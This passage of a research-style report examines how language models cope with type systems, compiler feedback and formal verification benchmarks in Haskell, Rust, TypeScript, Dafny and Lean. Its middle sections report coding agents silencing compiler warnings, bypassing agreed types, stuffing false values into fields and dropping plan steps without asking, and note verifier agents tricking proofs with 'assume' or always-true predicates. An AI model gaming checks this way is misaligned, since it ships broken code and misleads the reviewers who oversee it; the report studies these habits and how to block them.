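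The checker doesn't support calls to functions defined later in the file, although TypeScript allows them. In one exercise, a model began writing a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would have defined afterwards. The checker ruled out the rest of the name after `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program was well-typed but gave the wrong answer.

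The checker would have rejected 982 (23%) of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints. Biagiola and colleagues then trained two models to write code that the checker accepts. For Qwen2.5 32B, this raised the constrained score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints after the same training.

They also tested a checker that accepts every valid document in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. With this checker, the smallest model's share of exact answers rose from 31% to 48%, while an 80-billion-parameter model stayed at 62.5% because it already made almost no syntax errors. They then changed one rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign. The larger model's share fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time, even though every configuration could still be written without that space.

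These results suggest that a strict checker can harm a model that would otherwise have written correct code, especially if it rejects code the model normally writes. As models improve, the checker has fewer errors to prevent, but rejecting valid code can still do just as much damage.

### Letting the model see the error

In Rust, constrained decoding can also catch an error too late to repair it well. In the earlier `names` example, the code is still valid after the call to `push`, and the conflict arises only when the model generates `first` in the print statement. A constrained decoder can forbid that token, but the better repair is to go back two lines and copy the element instead of borrowing it. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) make this argument with a similar example in *Generative Compilation*. They add that the decoder gives the model no reason for rejecting a token.

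A coding agent usually relies on a compile-and-repair loop instead, in which the model sees the compiler's messages only after it finishes the program. How well this works depends on the model. When Mündler and colleagues gave models faulty TypeScript programs with their error messages, the smallest model's repairs compiled in about a third of cases, and Qwen2.5 32B's in almost nine out of ten.

In FPEval, asking GPT-5 in general terms to correct its Haskell code added 14 correct solutions to the original 287. Feedback from tests and code-analysis tools, together with instructions about common errors and good style, added 8. Lang and colleagues think the style requirements made the task harder.

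Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, with more rounds of compiler feedback. The models translated C libraries into Rust, or wrote small Rust tools that had to use recently changed library functions. The researchers chose these tasks because they often lead to compile errors. Without feedback, 65.9% of the results didn't compile, averaged over seven models and both tasks. With up to 15 or 20 rounds of feedback, the figure fell to 20.7%.

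A third method reduced it to 13.1%. While the model is writing, a program fills the gaps in the unfinished code with placeholders that fit any type and passes the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model stops and starts again with the error message. In the `names` example, the model could then copy the element.

Early feedback exposed half of the errors within 3 lines of their location, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on finished files. It also shortened the messages, from an average of 13.8 errors to 5.5, because early mistakes caused fewer subsequent errors. Ordinary type mismatches were the most common error and accounted for more than a third of the reports.

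antonvs, the Hacker News user who wrote that AI struggles with types in Rust and Haskell, was right about first attempts at tasks like these. Even Opus 4.8 failed to compile about half the time without feedback. With the ordinary loop, its failure rate fell to about 7% on both tasks, so most of its type errors were ones it could correct once it saw the compiler's message.

### How often well-typed programs are correct

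A Rust program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so removing compile errors gives more programs a chance to be correct. The results for Opus 4.8 on the translation task show how many of those programs are correct. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Compiler feedback | Does not compile | Passes all tests | Passes, among programs that compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 32.0% | 66% |
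| After each finished program | 7.5% | 61.0% | 66% |
| Also while writing | 2.6% | 62.3% | 64% |

Compiler feedback nearly doubled the share of correct programs by making more programs compile. The share of compiling programs that were correct stayed at about two thirds. GPT 5.3 Codex shows the same pattern, with 66%, 63% and 63% of its compiling programs correct. Results were similar for the smaller models tested on TypeScript. Among programs that compiled only with constrained decoding, 15 of 21 by Qwen2.5 32B and 17 of 26 by Gemma 2 27B were correct.

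Once nearly all programs compile, further type checking can do little to make more of them correct. In the last row of the table, removing the remaining compile errors would raise the share of correct programs by at most 2.6 percentage points, while about 35% of all programs compile but fail a test. Addressing those failures requires better tests, a specification or a more precise type.

The proportion varies with the task. When Opus 4.8 wrote the small tools that used changed library functions, all its programs compiled with the earliest feedback, and 87% passed their tests. The main difficulty there was that the model lacked information about the new functions. Compiler messages can supply some of that information, but they can't show that the model has misunderstood what a C library does.

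Among the programs that compiled in FPEval, GPT-5's Haskell programs passed the tests less often than its Java programs, so Haskell's stricter type system did not make them more reliable. The model may make more logical mistakes in Haskell, and the types in these exercises, such as `[Int] -> Int`, rule out few mistakes.

FPEval and both Rust tasks supplied the main function signatures, and the Rust tasks also supplied the data structure definitions. The models had to write code that fitted these types but did not have to choose them.

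## How models design types and how they get around them

In a new program, someone has to choose the types before anyone can write code to fit them. Compiler errors help a model correct code that doesn't match its types, but they don't show whether the types suit the problem. So antonvs's complaint about "non-trivial type schemas" may apply more to designing types than to satisfying them.

### Making invalid states unrepresentable

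Suppose an online shop stores each order like this:

```haskell
data Order = Order
  { items    :: [Item]
  , paidOn   :: Maybe Day
  , tracking :: Maybe String
  }
```

A `Maybe Day` is either a day or `Nothing`. The list of items can be empty or not, and each of the other two fields can be present or absent, so the type allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of order. In this shop every order has at least one item, and only paid orders ship. That leaves three valid kinds: unpaid, paid and shipped. Every function that handles orders must either check for the other five or trust that they never occur. The following types allow only the valid ones:

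```haskell
data Order = Order (NonEmpty Item) Status

data Status
  = Unpaid
  | Paid Day
  | Shipped Day String
```

`NonEmpty Item` is a list with at least one item. `Paid` holds the payment date, and `Shipped` holds the payment date and the tracking number. Programmers call this technique "making invalid states unrepresentable". The program checks for an empty list once, when it receives the order, and later functions don't have to repeat the check.

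A model needs only these declarations and a description of the function to write a function that takes an `Order`, but to choose the declarations it needs facts about the shop that may not appear anywhere in the code. For example, these types exclude valid orders if customers can pay on delivery or one order can go out in two parcels.

The choice also affects the whole program. If the shop starts to accept cancellations, `Status` needs a fourth case, `Cancelled Day`. Every function that distinguishes the cases may need a new branch, including those that write invoices, send emails and count sales. The program must also still read old orders from its database. GHC can warn about each function that lacks a branch, unless the function ends with a catch-all case, but whoever writes the branch must decide whether a cancelled order counts as a sale.

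### Dropped plans and silenced warnings

In *LLMs Will Cheese Your Types*, Justin Le (2026) describes programming in Haskell with coding agents since the start of 2026, on personal and professional projects. Le reports that even the newest models seldom design precise types unless told to. Instead, they check for missing values throughout the code, or filter duplicates out of a list instead of using a set, which cannot contain any. Le also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rarely produced adequate types for a non-trivial product.

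Models sometimes work around types that were explicitly agreed on beforehand, which Le calls "constraint-evading behavior". For example, a plan specifies `NonEmpty Int`, but the model writes a function that takes `[Int]` and checks whether the list is empty, because using the planned type would mean changing too much. Models have also written code that accepts arbitrary text where the plan called for an existing enumeration that lacked one case. Le acknowledges that a plan can turn out to be wrong, but wants the model to discuss the change first.

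Agents drop other parts of a plan too. In *rewriting interpreter in haskell* (2026), an agent porting a Rust program could not implement step-by-step evaluation and wrote a simplified version without asking. The author was still impressed by the Haskell code, and the two versions gave the same output on 20,000 random programs.

One workaround is to settle the types in a separate session before the model writes any other code. A programmer in the forum thread *Yet another opinion on LLMs* went further and wrote a server's types and business logic by hand, along with one request handler as an example. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote the remaining handlers and other routine code.

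Models can also turn off the compiler's warnings. Suppose a model adds `Cancelled` to `Status` but leaves some functions without a branch for it. If the model adds `-Wno-incomplete-patterns` to those files, GHC stops warning about the missing branches, and the program crashes when a cancelled order reaches one of the functions. Models also disable rules in HLint, a Haskell code checker, that forbid escape hatches. People sometimes have good reasons to silence a warning, but Le estimates, from impression rather than a count, that models do it as a shortcut 99% of the time.

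Warning suppression is fairly easy to block because it requires recognizable text. Le rejects such edits with hooks, scripts that the coding agent runs automatically, and lets only people silence warnings. A participant in *AI Haskell Generation* points out that strict warnings now take less work to adopt, since a programmer can turn them all into errors and have the model fix whatever breaks.

### A cancelled order marked as shipped

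Le rarely sees models weaken the types of existing functions. More often they leave an existing type unchanged and store new information where it doesn't belong. In the shop, a model could implement cancellation without adding a case to `Status`:

```haskell
cancel :: Order -> Order
cancel (Order items (Paid day)) = Order items (Shipped day "CANCELLED")
cancel order = order
```

This code type-checks, but it marks the order as shipped and puts the word "CANCELLED" where the tracking number should be. Suppose the program already contains this function:

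```haskell
statusEmail :: Order -> String
statusEmail (Order _ status) = case status of
  Unpaid         -> "We are waiting for your payment."
  Paid _         -> "We are packing your order."
  Shipped _ code -> "Your parcel is on its way: " ++ code
```

A customer who cancels a paid order now gets an email that reads "Your parcel is on its way: CANCELLED". A report that counts shipped orders also counts the cancelled ones.

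Le calls this "string stuffing" and has seen many versions of it. When an error type had no case for an invalid group, models reported the problem as an unknown user, as database error −1 or as a network error. They also put authors' affiliations in a list of authors' names. A model may represent a missing date as day 0 of Haskell's calendar, which is 17 November 1858.

The remedy is to avoid fields that accept any text or number. `Shipped` could hold a `Tracking` value instead of a `String`, but a simple wrapper would still allow `Tracking "CANCELLED"`. The module that defines `Tracking` should therefore keep the constructor private and export only a function that checks the format:

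```haskell
parseTracking :: String -> Maybe Tracking
```

The faulty `cancel` then doesn't compile. To get around the new type, the model would have to invent a plausible tracking number or edit the module, and a reviewer could see either change. The opening post of *Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a discussion among Scala programmers, similarly recommends separate types for project and organization identifiers because agents tend to mix up parameters.

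Sometimes a model extends an existing type when it should create a new one. In another of Le's examples, a program has a type that lists the US states and now has to handle Canada and Mexico as well. The model adds the two countries to the list. Functions meant only for states then need branches for Canada and Mexico, and the model writes branches that do nothing. It would be better to leave `State` as it was and define a new type:

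```haskell
data Region = Canada | Mexico | USState State
```

Functions that handle states can then keep the type `State` and never receive a country. A branch that does nothing may mean that the program needs another type.

### Why reviewers miss it

Reviewers usually read a diff, which highlights the lines an edit added or removed. The cancellation diff highlights the three lines of `cancel`, which look reasonable. It doesn't highlight `Status`, which should have gained a case, or `statusEmail`, which now sends a false message. A reviewer would have to remember both to notice the problem. If the model had added `Cancelled` to the type, GHC could have pointed to `statusEmail`.

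Le considers these failures the hardest to catch in review and suggests having an agent check for them. The agent would start from the functions that changed and examine how they use their types, even when the types did not change.

The amount of code models write makes careful review harder. The opening poster in *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* reports becoming less vigilant as AI produced large volumes of tidy code, and blames this for several production failures in a Kotlin system. A participant in *Haskell 💜 Vibes* (2026), a Haskell forum thread, says Claude's Haskell tends to use basic constructs where a suitable abstraction exists, so each diff looks fine but a few years of them turn the codebase into "soup".

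### Why models avoid changing types

Le blames these habits partly on training data full of untyped Python and JavaScript. In such languages, changing a shared data structure can break distant code without warning, so leaving the structure alone is often sensible. In Haskell, the compiler finds many of the places that need to change. Lang and colleagues found that models carry over habits from common languages, but their study covered coding style in short exercises, not the design of types.

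*beware llms pathological guardrailing* offers another explanation for a related habit. Models add needless error handling and default values, so a program with a wrong table name, for example, may appear to work until users run into the bug. The author blames reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. If training rewards code for not crashing, it could produce the same habit in any language. This report has no direct test of either explanation, and both could be true.

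Models may also avoid changes that affect many files. Le has seen models write in their reasoning that a new field would require too many changes to other types, and then choose "the simplest approach". The stated reason may not be the real cause of that choice. Avoiding such changes can be justified, since changing a type may break stored data or other services that use it.

Wide edits are often mechanical, and models can do a lot of mechanical work. One participant in *AI Haskell Generation* had Claude Code convert configuration code, from a total of about 45,000 lines, to Haskell over about three weeks. So inability is probably not the only reason models avoid wide edits.

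A third explanation is that the model loses the reasons for the plan. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the coding agent compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. The summary might include the fact that an order uses `NonEmpty` but leave out why, and the model may then treat the type as optional. Le reports that the original motivations often disappear after a few compactions. This is one programmer's observation, but guarding against the loss takes little effort. The programmer who converted the configuration code keeps the plan in a file, has Claude update it, and can clear the session at any time without losing the plan.

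### Type escape hatches in pull requests

We found no controlled study of how well models design types. Such a study could give models and people the same requirements, then compare which invalid states their types allow and how much code must change when the requirements change.

The closest evidence comes from *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Hassan and Hindle, 2026), which compares 545 type-related pull requests by agents with 269 by people. Pull requests are proposed changes to a project's code, and these came from TypeScript projects in a dataset downloaded in October 2025. TypeScript has an escape hatch, the type `any`, which switches off most checks on a value. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

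| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of `any` added per pull request | 2.16 | 0.24 |
| Different advanced type features per pull request | 5.50 to 6.74, depending on the agent | 2.66 |
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| Neither | 11.6% | 72.1% |

Agents added TypeScript's `any` type nine times as often as people did. They also used more of the other features that bypass checks, such as an assertion that a value is not missing. But they used more of the advanced features that don't bypass checks as well, so they were not simply writing TypeScript as if it had no types. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, while Cursor added about two and a half for each one it removed.

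Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of type safety. The results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the agents and people may have worked on different tasks. The counts are also per pull request, so agents would have higher counts for both kinds of feature if their pull requests were larger.

The study emphasizes that, despite these problems, projects accepted a larger share of the agents' pull requests than of the human ones. This doesn't show that reviewers were more lenient with agents, because most of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected. Among the pull requests that were decided, projects accepted about 91% of the human ones and 52% of the agents'.

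### Whether strong types help in practice

In 2025, two experienced Haskell developers at the consultancy Well-Typed worked on GHC and the build tool Cabal as part of a study by the research organization METR, mainly using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They found the models useful for small, well-defined changes, such as writing routine type-class instances or adding an error message that required small edits in many places. When a developer renamed a field, autocomplete could usually suggest the fix at each type error. But the models often proposed plausible code with the wrong design, and in large refactorings they tended to make random or incomplete changes.

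Others had less success that year. Leathers spent about four hours using Gemini to write a short Haskell program that read an identifier from a serial port and displayed it as a QR code. GHC's error messages were more helpful than the model. Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types* reports that agents could not understand the elaborate types in some TypeScript libraries and responded to type errors with changes that did not help.

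Reports from 2026 are more favorable. In the forum thread *After 7 years in production, Scarf has reluctantly moved away from Haskell*, a programmer with about 330,000 lines of Haskell calls the language an excellent target for models because its types act as guard rails. The programmer gets good results from Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes after prodding, and better results from Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) resisted type annotations for most of a 25-year career because they slowed down experimentation, but now finds them more attractive because an agent can write them.

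The founder of the software company Scarf says in the same thread that it moved much of its code to Python because of Haskell's build times. Its programmers want several agents to try different changes in parallel, each in a separate copy of the code, and each new copy may have to compile from scratch. Scarf kept its most performance-critical system in Haskell. The programmer with 330,000 lines can rebuild everything in under three minutes with optimization off, but advises avoiding type families because they slow compilation. So precise types can delay the compiler feedback that makes them useful to an agent.

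Another programmer, in *Haskell 💜 Vibes*, had used models to write Haskell, Python, Rust and TypeScript, and did not find the generated Haskell particularly more reliable. The comparison assumes equal effort on invariants, which in Python means writing type hints, assertions or comments. The programmer acknowledges that the Python problems may not have been complex enough to show a difference.

Strong types may make a difference only when the program has to change. One participant in *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* finds that models do well without them if the tests are good. But when the same participant had to refactor a fairly large Python project, written mostly by a model and containing a lot of repeated code, the model was poor at finding all the places that needed fixing. A compiler could have found those that depended on a changed type.

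## How models write proofs for functions and libraries

To verify a program, a language model usually has to write invariants, assertions and lemmas as well as code. It does this in a verify-and-repair loop, which works like the compile-and-repair loop for type errors but uses the verifier's messages instead of the compiler's.

### The verify-and-repair loop

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe an agent for Dafny that repeats these steps up to 20 times:

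1. A model writes a complete file with code and annotations.
2. A script checks that the original preconditions and postconditions are still there, and rejects escape hatches such as `assume`.
3. Dafny tries to verify the file. If it fails, it lists the unproved obligations with their positions in the code, and sometimes gives values for which an obligation is false.
4. Another model looks for tricks that the script missed, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true.
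5. If any check fails, the first model receives the feedback, its last attempt and a summary of lessons from earlier attempts.

Suppose a model has to write a method that adds the first n odd numbers, whose sum should be n². It submits this:

```dafny
method OddSum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures s == n * n
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
  {
    s := s + 2 * i + 1;
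    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is correct, but Dafny can't prove the postcondition. When the loop ends, i equals n, but the invariant doesn't constrain s, so Dafny must allow it any value. The missing invariant is `s == i * i`. It holds at the start, when both sides are 0, and each pass preserves it because i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)². Dafny accepts the method once this line is added.

The repair loop can stall because one error may have several causes. Suppose the model had put `i := i + 1` before the addition, so that the method returned 15 for n = 3 instead of 9. Dafny reports the same failed postcondition as it does for the correct code. If the model adds the invariant `s == i * i`, Dafny reports that the loop doesn't preserve it. If the model changes the invariant to `s == i * i + 2 * i`, the loop preserves it, but the postcondition fails again. A model that edits only the annotations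 will never succeed, because the fault is in the code.

A counterexample from the verifier does not always show whether the code or the invariant is wrong. For the correct code with the incomplete invariant, Dafny could give n = 3, i = 3 and s = 7, which the invariant allows but the program never produces. Running both versions on n = 3 would distinguish the wrong code from the correct code with the incomplete invariant. Verification may also fail when the code and invariant are both right, because the solver needs a hint.

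Feedback still helps a lot. *VeriContest* compared two ways of using ten attempts on 200 proof tasks. When GPT-5.5 made ten independent attempts, its success rate rose from 10.5% to 20.5%. When it received the failed proof and error messages before each new attempt, the rate rose from 14.5% to 48.5%. The gain per round shrank from 7 percentage points in the second round to 1.5 in the tenth. The much weaker GLM-4.7-Flash stayed at 2.5% no matter how many repair rounds it had, so a model has to be good enough to use the messages.

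### When the code makes the proof harder

Two correct programs for the same task can need very different proofs. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the largest number in a non-empty list. A recursive version compares the first number with the maximum of the rest. Its proof by induction is direct because the induction hypothesis is about that same maximum.

A shorter version goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. For [3, 7, 5], it starts with 3, replaces it with 7 and then has [5] left to read. The obvious induction hypothesis describes what happens if the program starts with 3 and reads [5], but the program now holds 7. The model has to prove a more general lemma that, for every starting value, the result is either that value or a number in the list, and is no smaller than any of them. The specification doesn't suggest this lemma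 because the lemma describes how the program works, not the maximum itself.

An agent that writes the code first may discover that the code is hard to prove correct only after writing much of the proof. In one task, which was to delete an entry from a red-black tree, an agent that tried to repair the tree's structure wrote 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. When it instead rebuilt the tree from the remaining entries, it finished in 1,176 lines. Li and colleagues therefore have the model plan the code and proof together.

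Other systems divide the proof into smaller goals. The MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* did this in Lean and raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2% with the same base model. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) let agents create other agents, each with its own copy of the project. An agent can spend dozens of steps on a lemma and return only the finished lemma, so its failed attempts don't fill the context of the agent that requested it. The hardest proofs used more than 300 such agents.

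### What the benchmarks ask for

Benchmarks of verified code differ in how much they give the model:

- **Proof only.** The specification and the code are fixed, and the model adds the proof. DafnyBench takes 782 verified Dafny programs and removes their invariants and assertions.
- **Code and proof.** Only the specification is fixed. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications for this task: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean.
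- **Specification, code and proof.** The model starts from a description in English. VeriContest measures this task and also each part separately.

VERINA and CLEVER, two Lean benchmarks from 2025 with 189 and 161 problems, cover all three parts, but most published scores are for proofs alone. In the table, "resolved" means that the system proved the statement either true or false. A statement can be false when the benchmark contains a mistake.

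| The model writes | Benchmark | Earlier result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | DafnyBench (Dafny) | 68.0% (2024) | 92.7% (June 2026), Breen and colleagues |
| Proof | VERINA (Lean) | 4.9% (2025) | 100% resolved (October 2026), Ganguly and colleagues |
| Proof | CLEVER (Lean) | 54.0% (March 2026) | 79.0% resolved (October 2026), Ganguly and colleagues |
| Proof | VeriContest (Verus) | 13.8% (2026) | 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs (October 2026), *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* |
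| Code and proof | Vericoding | – | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean (September 2025), Bursuc and colleagues |
| Code and proof | LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny | 11.6% in one attempt (June 2026) | 56.4% (June 2026), Breen and colleagues |
| Code and proof | VERINA (Lean) | – | 77.2% (2026), Li and colleagues |
| Specification, code and proof | VeriContest (Verus) | 5.3% (first version, May 2026) | 6.8% (revised version), *VeriContest* |

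The DafnyBench figure, obtained with Gemini 3.1 Pro, is 725 of 782 programs (93%). This may not be the record, since Bursuc and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that success on proof-only Dafny tasks had risen from 68% to 96% within a year. The two figures may count successes differently.

The VERINA scores also depend on whether disproofs count. In 2025 the company Harmonic proved 160 of the 189 statements and proved another 23 false, so it resolved 183 in total. The CLEVER figure is 113 of the 143 problems that work in a recent version of Lean. For AlgoVeri, another benchmark in the same comparison, Ganguly and colleagues resolved all 77 problems. In tests by Li and colleagues, the best score for code and proof together was 48.1%. Part of that difference comes from newer models and a different test set-up, and Li and colleagues also required an efficient algorithm.

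### Differences between the languages

In the vericoding results, models score three times as high in Dafny as in Lean. Dafny finds many proofs automatically, but the two languages were also tested on different sets of tasks, so the scores do not measure the effect of the language alone. Of the 6,368 Lean tasks that remained after quality checks, 4,006 came from a collection with no counterpart in Dafny or Verus. Tasks in that collection can require several functions and a proof that they work together. One asks for the insert and remove operations of a heap, along with a proof that removing the elements one by one gives a sorted list.

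On most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages from its previous attempt. Adding an English description did not significantly change the results. *VeriContest* found that formal specifications made ordinary coding harder. GPT-5.5 wrote correct Rust code for 97.5% of the problems when given the English description, 77.4% when given the formal specification and 84.5% when given both. Models often copied `int` and `nat`, which exist only in Verus specifications, into the executable code. The researchers suspect that models have seen far fewer specifications than English problem statements.

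### Verified programs that run out of time

LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny has 250 programming-contest problems with Dafny specifications. AxDafny's loop solved 75% of the easy problems and 28% of the hard ones. Later rounds kept helping on this benchmark, whereas on DafnyBench most of the gain came within the first five rounds. This makes sense because the agent has to find an algorithm as well as a proof on LiveCodeBench-Pro-Dafny.

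Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs into Python and ran the contest's own tests:

| | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium problems | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of these programs gave a wrong answer, but most were too slow. The specifications set no limit on running time, so an agent could choose a slow algorithm that was easy to verify. Dafny's translation into Python also slows programs down.

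### Specification, code and proof together

On VeriContest's 1,006 problems, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification 57.2% of the time, correct code 97.5% of the time and an accepted proof for given code 13.8% of the time. If these successes were independent, it would get all three right on about 7.7% of the problems (0.572 × 0.975 × 0.138). It actually did so on 6.8%, so the separate scores, of which the proof score was the lowest, roughly account for the low score on the full task.

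*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about certificates that prove too little, but it also compares results on the LeetCode problems in an earlier version of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 solved 5.51% of those problems in one attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 1.88%. The paper's own system of seven cooperating agents, also based on Opus 4.7, succeeded in 7.79% of 6,870 attempts, ten for each problem. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the budgets and procedures differ too much for a fair comparison. Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. On the revised version, GPT-5.5's scores for easy, medium and hard LeetCode problems average about 7%, close to the seven agents' score on the earlier one.

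### Proofs by newer models

By October 2026, proofs were no longer the weak point on this benchmark. Asymptotic, a company that makes a Rust verifier based on Lean, restated the specifications for its tool and translated the Rust programs into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. It reports in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all the theorems in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

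One theorem was about a function that reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from `cur` to `res`. For 123, the pair `(cur, res)` goes through (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 found the loop invariant that both numbers are non-negative and that continuing from the current pair leads to the expected answer. It finished the proof in about two minutes. Earlier in the year, Klaus and colleagues had reported that AI provers did not find loop invariants.

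Asymptotic's agents had advantages over the models in the original test. They could run Lean as often as they liked, submit up to 40 proofs for an official check and read other accepted proofs. The company therefore also tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. In that test, Opus 5.5 had no tools and up to ten attempts at each problem, with only the error messages from earlier attempts to help it. It solved 18 problems on the first attempt and 49 within ten.

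Both the model and the feedback seem to matter. On its first attempt, Opus 5.5 proved 18 (36%) of the problems, which were chosen for their long proofs, while GPT-5.5 had reached 13.8% on the whole benchmark. Ten rounds of feedback then raised Opus 5.5's score to 98%. However, the reference proofs had been public since May, so Opus 5.5 may have seen some of them in training. Prior exposure is a less likely explanation for the Lean proofs, because nobody had published any.

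A smaller test changed the model but kept the rest of the set-up the same, including access to Lean. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the sample theorems it attempted, at any effort setting. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, also a small model, proved all ten at medium effort for about $0.50 each.

If models can prove nearly every correct specification on this benchmark, then writing the specification is the main limit on the full task. GPT-5.5's 57% would then be the upper limit on its end-to-end score. Asymptotic's agents did not have to write specifications from English, so their result does not show how much newer models have raised that limit.

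### Proofs in two Rocq projects

Proofs in an existing project build on its definitions, notation and lemmas. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) measured how much showing these to the model helps. The study used 187 theorems about Haskell's `base` library, translated with hs-to-coq, and 579 theorems from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had one attempt at each theorem, with no feedback from Rocq.

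The models worked under four conditions. The fullest gave them everything before the theorem in its file, and the definitions and lemmas from elsewhere that the original proof used. The other three left out one or both of these. The table gives the share of theorems that each of two models proved.

| | Full context | Without the file | Without the other definitions | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
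| hs-to-coq, o4-mini | 51.9% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| hs-to-coq, GPT-4o | 49.2% | 39.0% | 44.4% | 25.7% |
| Verdi, o4-mini | 29.7% | 21.4% | 30.6% | 7.8% |
| Verdi, GPT-4o | 30.6% | 20.2% | 29.4% | 6.6% |

Context nearly doubled the success rate on the Haskell library and raised it about fourfold on Verdi. On Verdi, adding definitions from other files made almost no difference once the model had the earlier part of the file. The list of definitions came from the original proof, so these results may overstate how much context helps in practice. Someone proving a new theorem has no such list and must first find the relevant lemmas.

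Models found short proofs much easier than long ones, though they occasionally produced proofs with more than 20 tactics. Proof length could explain some of the difference between the projects, since 56% of the original proofs in the Haskell library had at most four tactics, compared with 23% in Verdi. Models may also have memorized some proofs, since both projects are public. A few of the longer proofs they wrote for Verdi matched the originals exactly, while in the Haskell library only short proofs did, which could happen by chance.

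Some of the models' proofs were better than the human ones. The original proof of one Verdi theorem used 29 tactics, but o4-mini proved it with four basic ones. It used the theorem just before it in the file, which states the same fact in contrapositive form ("if not B, then not A" in place of "if A, then B"). In a failed attempt at a simple theorem about comparing lists, GPT-4o mini repeated the same rewriting step until the output ended. The researchers saw this with several models and suggest that a low randomness setting may have caused it, but they did not test this.

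Proofs for Haskell libraries take people a lot of work too. The hs-to-coq developers needed 8.9 lines of proof for each line of code when they verified parts of `containers`, the library that provides Haskell's maps and sets. VeriContest's reference proofs average 158 lines for 37 lines of code, or about 4 to 1. The case study left out `containers`, whose proofs are much more complicated than those in `base`, so the study's scores are weak evidence of how these models would have done on that library.

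### When one task contains several theorems

Li and colleagues built the Lean4Commit0 benchmark from 108 open-source libraries, 65 in Python and the rest in Rust, C, C++ and Java. For each library, they described a few central functions in Lean and left the code and proofs blank. Some theorems connect several functions. In the task based on Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on remote machines, looking up a setting after storing it must return the stored value, and a higher-priority setting must override a lower-priority one.

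With the joint planning method, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 22.2% of these libraries and 74.6% of the VERINA problems. The other three models solved between 15.7% and 18.5% of the libraries. A Lean agent without planning instructions solved 9.3% to 13.9% of them.

Much of this gap could arise because a library counts as solved only if Lean accepts all its functions and theorems, and the average library has 4.8 theorems. If Opus 4.7 proved each theorem independently with probability 0.746, its success rate on VERINA, it would solve 0.746^4.8, or about 24%, of the libraries, which is close to the real figure. The same calculation gives 21% to 29% for the other models, somewhat more than they achieved.

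The calculation is rough, because theorems about the same library are not independent and a mistake in a shared definition can make all their proofs fail. But it shows that a library score of about 20% doesn't have to mean that each theorem is much harder.

The agents also had less budget per theorem on the libraries, because each task had a limit of $30 and three hours, whether it was one VERINA function or a whole library. On the libraries, they often came close to the time limit. A fairer comparison would give the same budget for each theorem and report the share of theorems proved. Each task supplied its own signatures and specifications, and the model wrote the code itself, so context was not the main obstacle and the benchmark does not test whether a model can navigate thousands of existing definitions.

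### Translated Rust programs

Ganguly and colleagues found that their agents, which had resolved nearly all the tasks in older benchmarks, proved only 52.7% of a new set of statements. They had a model write Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, translated 2,045 of the solutions into Lean with Aeneas, and generated 11,533 statements about them. They then gave the agents 30 minutes for each statement in a sample of 2,000. The success rate was 66.7% for easy problems and 37.6% for hard ones.

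These are single functions, so the number of theorems per task can't explain the result. The proofs are long because they must handle every loop and every possible failure that Aeneas makes explicit. One program sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. Its 67 lines of Rust become 281 lines of Lean. The agent added 307 lines to prove only that the program never fails and returns as many numbers as it received. The agent could not prove even that a 66-line merge sort with eight loops always returns a result.

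Asymptotic also translated Rust with Aeneas, yet Opus 5.5 proved every theorem, nine out of ten within nine minutes. The difference may come from how the two benchmarks chose their tasks. VeriContest dropped 354 problems because neither its agent nor a human expert could finish the proof within about 40 minutes, so every remaining problem had a known proof. Ganguly and colleagues did not filter their statements this way. A model wrote them, and although a testing tool removed those it could refute, some of the 943 unproved statements may be false. The two groups also used different models and gave them different amounts of time.

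A benchmark that keeps only problems with known proofs probably overstates how well models would do in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance whether the code is correct. An unfiltered benchmark can make models look worse than they are, because it may include false statements, which no prover can prove.

### Larger code bases

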